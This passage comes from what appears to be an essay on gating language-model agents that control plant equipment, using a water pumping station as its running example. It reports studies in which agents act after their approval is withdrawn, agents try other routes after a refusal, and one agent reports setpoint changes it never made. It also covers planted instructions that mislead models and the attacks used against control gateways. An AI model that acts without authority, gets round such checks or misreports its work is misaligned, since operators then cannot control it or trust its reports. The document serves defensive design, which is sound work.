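Rare actions are harder to judge. If the station changes over its pumps once a fortnight, a faultless year gives 26 cases. By the same calculation as for recommendations, the agent could still get as many as one changeover in nine wrong. Ten setpoint moves a day give 3,650 cases a year, and a faultless record puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1 in 1,200. A station can therefore learn enough to loosen the limits on PIC-12 within a year or two, but its record of pump changeovers will stay small for decades. The sensible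 policy is to let promotion widen the limits in the fourth stage and to keep a person approving every command in the fifth.

Moving an agent down should be quicker. Any operator on shift should be able to do it alone, without waiting for proof of a fault. Some events should do it automatically:

- A write reaches the plant without a valid approval.
- The agent continues after one of its stop conditions.
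- The agent meets a refusal and tries another route to the same result.
- Someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools.
- Someone changes the plant in a way that affects the task, such as fitting a larger pump.

The plant can also change without anyone intending it. ISACA warns that a model trained on last year's conditions can get worse unnoticed as equipment ages, so a promotion needs an expiry date and a fresh review. An ordinary refusal, however, should not lead to demotion. The Toronto laboratory's checks mostly caught duplicates and a busy queue, and Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly ask for tools they don't have. If every such request led to demotion, every agent would be demoted within days.

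### Whether good conduct carries over

There are good reasons to doubt that an agent's conduct at one stage predicts its conduct at the next, although any promotion assumes it does. An agent that only proposes actions never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Once it can write to the control system, each action changes the readings on which it bases the next, so a small misjudgement can compound.

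Changing the limits can also change how an agent behaves inside them. Liu and colleagues ran the same agent on replays of their laboratory data with different injection limits. Under tighter limits, it typically measured the best sample at around its seventh injection. When the limit allowed it to measure all 28 samples, it worked through them in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran only one campaign at the larger limit, so the difference may not appear in repeated runs. If it does, a year of careful moves between 7.9 and 8.1 bar is weaker evidence than it seems of how the agent will behave between 7.0 and 8.5 bar.

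An agent also becomes a more attractive target for attackers when it gains power. They have little reason to plant malicious instructions for software that can only write a report, but more reason once it can open valves. The agent's clean record comes from the earlier period, when it was less likely to be attacked.

A site can reduce the gap between stages with a shadow trial, in which the gateway logs each write the agent would have made and then discards it. This reveals crude errors without affecting the plant. However, the plant responds only to the operator's writes, so once the agent would have chosen a different setpoint, every later reading reflects the operator's choice rather than the agent's.

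A better trial sends the agent's commands to the plant only after the operator confirms each one. The agent then has to deal with the consequences of its own actions, and the site can use the operator's refusals to measure its errors. After that, the site can stop requiring confirmation within a very narrow range, such as 7.9 to 8.1 bar on a weekday morning when an engineer is on site. If the trial record was misleading, the pressure will be slightly wrong, and PIC-12 can correct it within a minute.

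Supporters of staged approval can fairly say that the scheme needs only weak predictions when each step is this small. That argument fails for actions that can't be divided into small steps, such as stopping P-101. For those actions, Microsoft's position is more convincing. An agent should always need a person's approval to take them, however good its record, even though the site must then have someone available to approve each one.

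## Making an approval hold until the command takes effect

When the evening operator approved stopping P-101 at 15:10, the gateway checked P-102 and the pressure again before it sent the command. Some time always passes between an approval and the action it permits, perhaps a few milliseconds, or several minutes if the command waits in a queue. The approval is only useful if it still fits the command and the state of the plant when the command takes effect.

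### What can change after approval

Suppose the operator approves a write of 8.0 bar to PIC-12. Before the PLC stores the number, any of the following could happen:

- A software fault or an attacker replaces 8.0 bar with 18.0 bar.
- The write goes to PIC-13, a controller on a different main.
- The plant changes, for example because a pump fails or a fitter switches it to local.
- The operator withdraws her approval because a crew has just reported a leak.

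With a setpoint of 18.0 bar, PIC-12 would open the valve fully, and the safety system might then stop both pumps and cut off the town's supply. A substituted setpoint of 9.5 bar could do more damage, because it is too low to trip the safety system.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in language-model agents using 66 realistic tasks. They tried rewriting the agents' prompts, monitoring for changes, and fusing tools to shorten the gap between the check and the action. Together, these measures cut the vulnerabilities in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%. This modest gain suggests that a site can't rely on improving the agent alone and needs a check outside it.

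Approvals can also fail for reasons other than delay. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had published and fixed. In five, an approval still applied after something changed, such as when someone rewrote a script that the user had approved running. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. One product showed the user a command without some of its arguments, then ran it with them. Thirteen of the flaws came from a single product, so the counts don't show how common either problem is. The flaws do show that rechecking at the last moment is not enough if the original approval was vague about what it covered.

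### From approval to a single write

Das (2026), in *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, proposes a remedy for industrial commands, and uses a write of 8.0 bar to a controller labelled PIC-12 as the example. Applied to the pumping station, it works roughly as follows:

1. The gateway holds the requested write and puts it into a standard form that lists the device, the field, the value, the units and the operating mode. The site has to decide beforehand whether 8.0 bar and 800 kPa count as the same command.
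2. The gateway computes a hash of this standard form. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing 8.0 to 18.0 produces a different one.
3. A protected checking service, which the agent can't alter, confirms that the value is within range, the equipment is in remote mode, the interlocks are clear and any permit to work covers the job. If the site requires a second person's approval, the check fails without it.
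4. The service records its evidence and issues an authority for this one write. In Das's example, the authority expires after five seconds and only one named component can use it.
5. That component, the last one able to refuse, recomputes the hash from the command it is about to send. It also checks the mode, the expiry time and whether anyone has already used the authority.
6. If everything matches, it marks the authority as used and carries out the write as one operation. Otherwise it does nothing.

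At the pumping station, the gateway is the last component that can refuse a command, because the PLC accepts any Modbus write that reaches it. If a command for 18.0 bar arrives with an authority for 8.0 bar, the hashes differ and the gateway refuses the command. Select-before-operate would not catch this error if the sender used the wrong value in both the select and operate messages, because it compares the messages with each other and not with what a person approved.

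The five seconds start after the operator has approved, so they limit how long the command can sit in a queue without reducing her time to decide. Das also requires a fresh check of the mode and interlocks when a queued write reaches the front of the queue, because a fitter may have switched the pump to local control in the meantime.

The gateway has to use up the authority and carry out the command in a single operation. Otherwise, two copies of a command could arrive together and both be carried out before the authority is marked as used. Writing 8.0 bar twice is harmless, but repeating a command to open a valve by another 5% would open it by 10%. Even with a single operation, the PLC's reply can get lost, leaving it unclear whether the write took effect, so the gateway should read the setpoint back before anyone requests a new authority.

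The draft's checking service compares version numbers that change when someone revokes an approval or edits the rules, but the pseudocode for the final check doesn't compare them again. An operator who revoked her approval two seconds after the service issued the authority might therefore be unable to stop the write. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a design for robots that navigate using language models, avoids this problem. Every revocation raises a permission version number, each command carries the number that was current when the system issued it, and the robot's final filter rejects any command with an old number.

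Das's proposal, like Morrison's, is an individual's Internet-Draft and not a standard. Its logic is sound, but it reports no implementation or tests, so it gives a site no evidence that the checks work on real equipment. By Das's own estimate, they would typically take well under 1 to 5 milliseconds. The draft also mentions an international patent application on related ideas, which a vendor would want to look into first.

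It also matters who holds the password or key that the PLC or gateway accepts. When a person both approved and carried out a change, her login tied the two together. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's software may hold the key while the person reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can go ahead without her. In the paper's design, only a separate adapter holds the key. Before acting, the adapter checks for a record that ties the approval to the exact item, the version of the rules and the steps the software took. The record includes the evidence the reviewer saw, which would be useful after an accident. The paper's own evidence comes from reconstructing past decisions in software, translation and writing, and it excludes continuous actions, so it shows only that such records are feasible.

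None of this helps if the agent can reach the PLC by a route that avoids the gateway.

### A simulated excavator

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test on machinery, using a simulated 30-tonne excavator. An operator specifies where the machine may dump soil, which movements it may use and within what limits. A language model proposes an action, and conventional software turns the proposal into an exact motion and checks that the machine can perform it.

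The gateway then issues a lease, a signed authorisation that can be used only once. The lease specifies the action, the exact motion, the machine's starting position, the operator's current instructions and an expiry time. When the excavator is about to move, the gateway briefly blocks permission changes while it checks the lease, compares the hashes and confirms that the operator still allows the action. It also measures how far the joints have drifted since approval. If every check passes, it marks the lease as used and releases the motion.

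In the main test, each of 14 versions of the gateway received 552 attacks and 120 legitimate requests. The full version released no unauthorised motion and accepted every legitimate request. Another version checked only that the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused before motion began, and made all its other checks at approval. It released 120 unauthorised motions, in cases where someone had revoked permission, switched the target or instructions, or changed the machine's state after approval. A short-lived, single-use lease is therefore not enough unless the gateway also rechecks the conditions for approval before motion begins.

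The gateway version that checked only whether a motion was physically possible released 504 unauthorised motions, as many as a version with no checks. The remaining 48 attacks could not have produced an unauthorised motion under any version.

The recheck also has to tolerate small changes. A version that required the machine to be in exactly the same position as at approval stopped every attack, but it also rejected 24 of the 120 legitimate requests because the position had drifted by 4 mm. A pumping station would have the same problem, since the pressure in a main never stays at exactly 7.52 bar. The operator therefore has to approve a range of conditions along with the command, such as "pressure between 7.3 and 7.7 bar, P-102 running".

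The checks took a median of 0.50 milliseconds and 2.58 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. This delay is negligible for a pump command and probably acceptable for most supervisory writes.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues also closed the dumping site while the excavator was moving with a full bucket. When the gateway checked permission only at the start, the machine carried on and dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres in the closed site. When a monitor kept checking permission and triggered a planned stop, the maximum fell to 0.33 cubic metres, including soil that was already falling when the site closed and that no software could have stopped. With the monitor, no soil landed in the site if it closed before dumping began.

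These results are good evidence for the design, but the figures would probably be worse on a real machine. The simulation paused the excavator while the software calculated how to stop it, which took a median of 142 milliseconds of computing time. A real excavator would have kept moving and dumping during that time. The study also assumed that attackers couldn't reach the hydraulics directly and that the operator, permission records, motion software, sensors, clocks, gateway and the software driving the machine were all trustworthy, so it didn't test attacks such as falsifying a joint sensor. The same team wrote the attacks and the defence, so the result of zero out of 552 doesn't show how the gateway would fare against attacks the team didn't think of.

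### What agents do when approval disappears

An agent could in principle notice that it no longer has permission. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 invented office and software tasks. The agent's instructions allowed it to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The agent received either no signal, a plain notice, or a tool for checking the current status.

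| Model | Completed without authority, no signal | After a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the requests. Some of the cases in the first column were unavoidable because the agent couldn't see the change. But even when the agent could have found the change by rereading the data, every model went ahead more than half the time. Telling the agent works well with the stronger models, but only GPT-5.6 Sol can be relied on to ask. A gateway should therefore notify the agent whenever someone withdraws an approval, and also refuse the write in case the notice arrives too late.

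Santos-Grueiro calls the remedy commit-time authorisation. At the moment of action, the system must find a single approval that meets every condition: it is live, it covers this exact command, the facts behind it are still true, and any earlier steps are complete. The need for a single approval is easy to miss. Suppose an operator approves stopping P-101 under version 7 of a plan. An engineer issues version 8, and a supervisor approves the stop under that version and then withdraws his approval. If a gateway checks separately whether there is a live approval and whether someone approved the current plan, the command passes both checks, although no live approval covers version 8.

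The same rule also catches a problem that can occur without an attacker. In one test, all five models sent two approved changes together, and the first altered the record that the second approval depended on. Ordinary software carried out both changes, while the protected version refused the second. In a pump changeover, starting P-102 changes the pressure and the load on the power supply, so an earlier approval to stop P-101 may rest on readings that no longer apply.

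When one server holds the approvals and another carries out the write, Santos-Grueiro uses a short-lived reservation much like Das's authority. The reservation can stay valid after a revocation, until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces that risk but makes more legitimate commands fail. In one test, with 16 threads running in a single client process, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds, but all those aimed at separate targets finished when given ten seconds. A site has to measure its own delays before choosing how long reservations last. The checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

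No unauthorised change got through the protected systems, but this was nearly guaranteed because the study judged the results by the same rule the systems enforced. In a set of coding tasks, the approval to publish to a live system disappeared without warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish anyway in all 12 runs. After the system refused, they published to a separate test system in 11 runs and stopped in one. Publishing to the test system was correct, because it was the fallback named in the instructions and had its own approval. At a plant, an agent that is refused and has no named fallback may look for one. Its instructions should specify what it may do instead, even if that is only to tell the operator.

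The tests used software services, so they don't show how agents would behave when controlling a pump. The design's formal proofs hold only if the approval servers are honest, the rules are complete and nothing can bypass the final check.

### Approvals that get lost, and refusals that don't count

An approval can also fail if the approved work never happens. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) require an approval system both to prevent rejected work and to ensure that approved work is completed while its conditions still hold. They tested three models on 100 retail tasks, approving the action in one run and rejecting it in another. None of the 300 rejected actions took place, but the agents left seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished, usually because they asked for confirmation again.

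The software around the models did much worse. One popular framework, CrewAI, lost 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed certain paused workflows. It had saved the approval but not the fact that the action still had to be carried out. Another framework lost one of two approved actions whenever both approvals arrived in the same message.

A lost approval is mostly a nuisance in an office, but it could be dangerous at the pumping station. If the operator approves both "start P-102" and "stop P-101", and the software loses the first approval, the town has no pump running. The gateway guards against this by checking P-102 before the stop, provided the check relies on a measurement and not on the agent's report.

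Deng and colleagues also examined 59 publicly shared workflows, built with the automation tool n8n, that asked a person to approve or reject an action. Four carried out the action after a rejection. Three of these did not check the answer, and the fourth followed its path for rejections but recorded the status as "Approved". The sample favoured workflows with clear approval steps, so 4 in 59 is not an estimate for workflows in general. These failures are still a good reason for a site to press "reject" during commissioning and see what happens, since all four workflows would have passed a check that the button exists.

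In another test, closer to plant work, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account, and another payment then used up the reserve. The transfer still went through in all four cases for each model. In other runs, the user typed a new message withdrawing one transfer and approving a different one, but the software executed the old transfer before it processed the message. Similarly, an operator who types "leave P-101 running" into a chat window may not have revoked the earlier approval. Revocation therefore needs its own control, connected directly to the gateway.

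### Stopping safely after revocation

Revoking an agent's permission is a software change and can take effect at once, but the equipment may be halfway through a movement. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint on governing autonomous machines, therefore separates withdrawing a system's authority from physically stopping it.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study of factory humanoids, therefore defines the safe state as standing balanced with the motors still powered. Machinery standards allow three kinds of stop, depending on the hazard: cutting power immediately, making a controlled stop and then cutting power, or making a controlled stop and keeping the power on.

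The excavator study measured how much the choice of stop matters by comparing a planned stop, in which the arm slows smoothly and the bucket curls back to hold its load, with freezing the target position. The soil figures come from closures at any point in the movement, and the other figures come from closures while the loaded arm was swinging.

| Response when the site closes | Most soil dumped in the closed site | Peak swing torque, as a share of the normal limit | Swing back after stopping | Time to settle |
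|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1.23 m³ | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Freeze the target position | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Planned stop | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

Freezing kept slightly more soil out of the closed site than the planned stop did, but it drove the swing motor to its limit and threw the arm back by almost 25 degrees. The planned stop would be much better for anyone standing beside the machine. However, it let the arm travel up to another 33 degrees before stopping, so it can't replace an emergency stop when a person is in the way.

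Pumps have similar problems. Suppose the station's routine for stopping P-101 closes a valve beyond the pump over 60 seconds and then cuts the motor, so that the flow falls gradually. The operator revokes the agent's approval after 40 seconds. If the valve stops where it is and the motor keeps running, the pump pushes against a nearly closed valve and starts to overheat. If the motor loses power at once, the remaining flow stops abruptly and may send a pressure surge down the main. It is safer to finish the routine or reopen the valve, and which is better depends on whether P-102 is running.

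An operator can't work that out in the few seconds after she presses "revoke", so an engineer has to decide it beforehand for each point in the stage, and the stage's approval should include the answer. The PLC should carry out the stop, because the agent has just lost its permission to write and may be the reason for the revocation. The rehearsal in simulation already covers equipment failure, and it should also include a revocation at the worst moment.

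An agent that has reached a safe condition still needs permission to continue. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a robot arm that an operator steers remotely. If she keeps pushing it towards something it must not touch, the arm returns to its starting position. The system then discards her last target and stays paused until she authorises it again. The excavator also needed a new lease after every stop, and it finished the job in all 96 runs once the site reopened. The pumping station's gateway should therefore delete any queued commands when a stage ends early. Otherwise an old "stop P-101" command could take effect as soon as someone restored the agent's access.

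### What binding cannot do

All of these methods bind an approval to a command, so that the plant receives what the person approved or nothing. They don't ensure that the approval was a good decision. If the operator means to approve 8.5 bar and approves 9.5 by mistake, the hash will match, the authority will be fresh, and the gateway will deliver 9.5 bar to PIC-12 exactly once. An approved range might catch the mistake, but only if someone set it sensibly.

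Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) point out in *AuthGuard-R* that a signature on a robot's instructions shows who approved the mission and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the mission is safe or correctly written. They therefore require every command to pass two separate checks, one for permission and one for physical safety. In a preliminary test with two language models, planted instructions such as a false change of destination misled the models in 109 of 240 trials, and the permission check stopped all 109. This worked because each trial had a correct mission to compare against. If the operator had signed for the wrong room, the permission check would have let the robot go there.

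## The case for approving limits instead of single actions

People are more likely to approve the right thing if they have time to examine it, and operators on shift often lack that time. People who favour approving limits would therefore have the decision made in advance. An engineer works out how far PIC-12's setpoint can safely move, how fast and under what conditions, and a named owner approves this operating envelope once. Software that the agent can't alter then checks every write against the envelope, and the agent acts without asking as long as it stays within the limits.

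The engineer can simulate the extremes, look up the age of the pipes and ask a colleague to look for errors in the numbers. An operator who gets a request at 3 a.m. has no time for any of that. The software also applies the same limits to the fortieth write of the night as to the first. Plants already rely on this kind of approval for control logic such as PIC-12's.

Some supporters go further and argue that frequent human approval makes control worse. The plant keeps changing while a request waits, so a setpoint that was right at 6:00 may be wrong by the time the operator enters it at 6:12. Operators also mistype values. At a hypothetical rate of one error in 500 entries, an operator who makes 96 entries a day would enter a wrong value about every five days. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators at Google's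 data centres found an AI's cooling recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

### How software enforces an envelope

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a working air-handling plant. A safety layer outside the agent ran every write through a fixed sequence of checks. The list below gives those checks in order, with invented limits for an agent that trims PIC-12 overnight.

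1. **Permitted tags.** A tag is the name of one reading or setpoint in the control system. Only PIC-12's setpoint is on the list, so a command to P-102 fails here.
2. **Permitted range.** The value must lie between 7.4 and 8.2 bar.
3. **Recent human command.** The layer refuses the write if a person has changed anything in the last 30 minutes.
4. **Absolute limits.** The plant's own software allows no automated setpoint outside 7.0 to 8.8 bar, whatever range someone chose for tonight.
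5. **Step size.** One write may move the setpoint by at most 0.1 bar.
6. **Hourly and cumulative change.** All moves, up and down, may add up to 0.3 bar in any hour and 0.6 bar in the night.
7. **Waiting time.** Five minutes must pass between writes, so that the pressure can respond before the agent reacts to it.

If the write passes, the layer sends it, reads the value back and records it. It records refusals too.

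The limits on change slow a faulty agent down, which gives the operator a fair chance to notice the fault. Suppose the agent starts at 8.0 bar and lowers the setpoint whenever it can. It reaches 7.7 bar after ten minutes and then has to wait until an hour after its first move before lowering the setpoint again. It can't reach 7.4 bar until 70 minutes after it began.

By then the agent has used up its 0.6 bar for the night and can't raise the pressure again before the town wakes up. If the site counted only the distance from the starting value, the agent could raise it again, but it could also move the pressure up and down all night. It is better to keep the strict count and let the gateway restore the morning setpoint itself.

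The check for a recent human command has a similar gap. A 30-minute timer only delays the agent in undoing the operator's change, so the check can't replace the rule that her override ends the agent's permission.

### Fourteen runs on an air-handling plant

Joo and Kim's plant dries air for a test chamber, using commercial equipment of the kind found in industrial dry rooms. Several research groups use the plant daily. Most runs used GLM-5.2, a large model whose parameters anyone can download, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents knew their goal but had to learn from the refusals which setpoint they could change and what its limits were.

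| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a band from −24 to −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, with anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counting as success |
| Setpoint the agent could change | Humidity, 3% to 7% | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs that reached the band | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time from first accepted command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

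Both failed runs began with a chamber still warm from other users' experiments, so the band may have been unreachable. In one, the agent sent no command for over three hours. The layer stopped the other run after rejecting five commands in a row.

The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint that wasn't allowed in that run, nine would have exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The agents disregarded limits less often than this count suggests, because they could only find out whether a setpoint was allowed by trying it. Still, without the layer, all 25 commands would have gone to the controller.

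The agents' reports were unreliable. In at least four runs, they described setpoint changes they hadn't made. During the three hours without a command, one agent reported five changes and gave read-back values for four of them. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. Anyone who supervises an agent inside an envelope therefore has to read the layer's log instead of the agent's summary.

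The study is good evidence that an independent layer can contain a language model on real equipment, but weaker evidence that the agent is worth having. Joo and Kim did not compare the live runs with an operator or an ordinary control program doing the same tasks, which involved only one setpoint and a fairly wide target. Nobody sent commands to the plant during the runs, so they did not test the check for a recent human command.

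### A simple controller in reserve

The safety layer checks commands, but a setpoint that was safe when the agent sent it may become dangerous as the plant changes. The Simplex arrangement deals with this by monitoring the plant itself. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

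*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) divides the Simplex architecture into three parts: a capable but not fully trusted controller, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. At the pumping station, the agent would choose setpoints until the monitor detected a problem. PIC-12 would then hold the pressure at 7.5 bar, regardless of the agent's setpoints.

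The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Engineers call the set of conditions from which it can do so its region of attraction. A rough rule for when to switch is:

switching pressure = highest safe pressure − fastest rise × (time between checks + recovery time)

Suppose the pressure must stay below 9.0 bar and can rise by at most 0.05 bar a second. The monitor checks every 2 seconds, and PIC-12 needs 8 seconds to stop a rise. The monitor then has to take over at 9.0 − 0.05 × (2 + 8), or 8.5 bar. If the engineers can only prove that PIC-12 stops a rise within 16 seconds, the monitor has to take over at 8.1 bar, and the agent can no longer operate between 8.1 and 8.5 bar.

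The agent's freedom thus depends on how much the engineers can prove about the simple controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to recover some of that freedom by calculating the safe region for current conditions instead of using one worst-case region throughout. Their system kept a mobile robot safe while they injected faults. A pumping station could similarly use one switching pressure for a single pump and a lower one for two.

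Simplex can cause trouble if control keeps passing back and forth. It helps to leave a gap between the threshold for taking control and the threshold for returning it. The monitor might take over at 8.5 bar and give control back only when the pressure falls below 8.0, or wait for the operator to decide. Nesti and colleagues found that the fallback prevented failures on a laboratory pendulum and a small rover. Both respond much faster than a water main but are far simpler.

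Simplex is attractive for language models because nobody has to verify the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible. The monitor and the simple controller still have to be correct. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a version for whole hierarchies of agents, notes that the main worry about digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault shared by every identical copy. If a water company installed the same monitor at 20 stations, any fault in its design would be present at all 20.

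### Learned controllers that have run real plants

Two deployments from before the current wave of language-model agents show that people can give a learned controller direct control of large equipment. Both used models built for one process.

Google's system had been advising data-centre staff since 2016, and by August 2018 it was running the cooling at several sites. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of different combinations of settings and discarded low-confidence actions. It checked the best remaining option against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked it again. Operators could switch smoothly from AI control to the ordinary rules at any time.

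According to Gamble and Gao, energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, although the company had deliberately kept the system to a narrow operating range. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the savings from the earlier advisory system at around 40%. The two figures may have different baselines, but comparing them doesn't show that removing the operators' approval saved more energy, and the clearer benefit was less work. There seems to be no public account of whether the system was still running in 2025 or 2026.

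The other case has a longer record. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators adjusted two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes to hold its liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had failed to automate the job. The automation company Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score.

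For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The controller then moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran for 35 days in January and February 2022 and that the products met their specifications. After about a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted it and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. In 2026, an ENEOS manager said it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

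Operators could stop the controller and return to normal control, but some apparently felt they needed permission. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A site that relies on operators to intervene should tell them that they never need permission to do so.

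The accounts also leave it unclear how long any one version ran, which matters to a site that approves each version separately. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but the later customer story says a new version started in April 2022, after a shutdown.

Yokogawa has since moved to a larger process, acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant. Yokogawa (2025) says that several coordinated controllers now run the process with 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gas) and about 5% less power. These were initial results in October 2025, when the evaluation was still under way. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article. Four years of routine production are still hard to dismiss, since a company has little reason to keep a controller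 that spoils its product.

### Permitted moves that combine into a hazard

An envelope that checks each setpoint separately can allow a dangerous combination. In an invented example, the agent is allowed to let the station's tank fall to 30% overnight and to raise the pressure to 8.2 bar for the four-hour morning peak. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, and more water leaves it than enters during the peak, so it could run dry if it starts the peak at 30%.

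| Tank at start of peak | Pressure | Net outflow per hour | Time until empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2 bar | 100 m³ | 9 hours |
| 30% | 7.8 bar | 60 m³ | 5 hours |
| 30% | 8.2 bar | 100 m³ | 3 hours |

Each setting is acceptable if the other is set cautiously. Together they empty the tank an hour before the peak ends, and checking each setpoint separately would not block either write.

Something similar happened in the two-heater experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz. Each heater had its own power limit. In one case the language model gave both heaters the same power, well within their limits, and overheated the one that was already hotter. The models in that study are old and newer ones may well avoid the mistake, but the limits would still allow it.

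Engineers can add limits on combinations. For the tank, a single rule that the water in it must cover four hours of expected net outflow would be enough. Finding all the rules that matter is harder. Testing every combination of highest and lowest values takes four tests for two setpoints, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. These tests are sufficient only if every mixture of two safe settings is also safe, which isn't true of many plants. The order and timing of moves can also matter.

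A cruder remedy is to let the agent change only one setpoint, as Joo and Kim did. This rule can block sensible combinations along with dangerous ones. Of the 15 commands for a forbidden setpoint, 11 were for the chilled water, which the plant's own guidance advises adjusting together with the supply air. Several actors can also create a dangerous combination while each stays within its own limits, so Du and colleagues want an agent to have exclusive control of the equipment it moves, subject to immediate override by the operator.

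A Simplex monitor gives some protection against combinations that nobody foresaw, because it checks the result rather than the commands. It can catch a hazard only if a sensor measures it and there is still time to recover. For the tank, the monitor would have to track the water level as well as the pressure.

### When the limits no longer fit the plant

Someone approved the range of 7.4 to 8.2 bar for an ordinary night with both pumps available. If a main bursts, the pressure drops, and the agent may respond by raising the setpoint to 8.2 bar. Every write is within the limits, but the higher setpoint pushes more water out through the break.

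The envelope should therefore name the plant conditions it covers and expire automatically when they end. It might require both pumps to be available, the flow to be below a stated figure and no maintenance permit on the station. In Vyas and Mercangöz's proposed design, the plant's current state serves as the envelope and determines which moves the agent may make. If the agent can't find a valid move within a set number of attempts, control passes to a cautious fallback or a person.

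This works for conditions that an engineer has listed. The list won't include a burst that nobody anticipated, so the gateway should withdraw permission whenever the combination of readings falls outside the approved conditions. Faulty sensors can still hide a change in conditions. Automatic expiry may also return control to the operator in the middle of an emergency, when she has the least time to take it, so the fallback must stay safe long enough for her to work out what has happened.

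An agent can also cause harm by doing nothing, and limits on its writes can't prevent that. If it is supposed to raise the pressure at 6 a.m. but only reports that it has, as the agent in the air-handling study did, the town will have low water pressure that morning. An envelope therefore needs deadlines as well as limits. If PIC-12's setpoint isn't at 8.0 bar by 6:00, the gateway should set it.

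### What carries over to a general agent

The controller at Yokkaichi could only move two valves. It couldn't read maintenance records, use other tools or write reports. Its four good years are therefore very weak evidence of how often a language model would choose a bad setpoint, ask for the wrong equipment or report a change it never made.

Supporters can reply that an envelope doesn't depend on the agent's character. If the permitted list contains two valves, a language model can move only those two valves, and PIC-12 responds to a number the same way however it was chosen. I think this reply is right about containment, as long as the agent has no other route to the controller. The air-handling runs support it.

 

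Containing an agent doesn't mean it will do the job well, and containment gets harder as the agent's work broadens. A range, a step size and a waiting time make sense as limits on a pressure, but much less so for closing a maintenance ticket, rewriting an alarm message or choosing which pump to service first. For those actions, a site can only permit or forbid the whole action, or ask a person.

### The envelope needs an owner too

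Approving an envelope means approving a stage that is longer and wider than "start P-102", so it needs the same protections. A mistake in a single approval affects one write, but a limit set 0.5 bar too high affects every night until someone finds it. The envelope's owner should therefore be an engineer who understands the process and has seen the extremes in simulation. The shift operator knows what is unusual about that night, so she should also accept the envelope at the start of her shift and be free to refuse it.

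Like a promotion, the approval needs an expiry date and should end early if the model or the plant changes. ENEOS's staff were still refining their controller after its use had become routine, and under this rule each new version would have needed a new approval.

A request outside the approved range should trigger a hold point. If the agent requests 8.4 bar and the limit is 8.2, the gateway keeps the current setpoint and refers the request to the operator. The operator can approve that one write under the rules for the higher risk class, which covers changes outside the approved range, but that approval shouldn't widen the range for later requests.

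Frequent requests at the limit may mean that the agent is misbehaving or that the limit is wrong. In the air-handling study, the cumulative limit allowed the chamber to warm by only about 0.5 °C, but the task required 0.6 °C, and nine commands ran into the limit. An engineer reading the log the next morning could decide whether to change the limit or the task, whereas an operator seeing the same request for the ninth time is more likely to just approve it.

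## Can people check an agent's actions in time?

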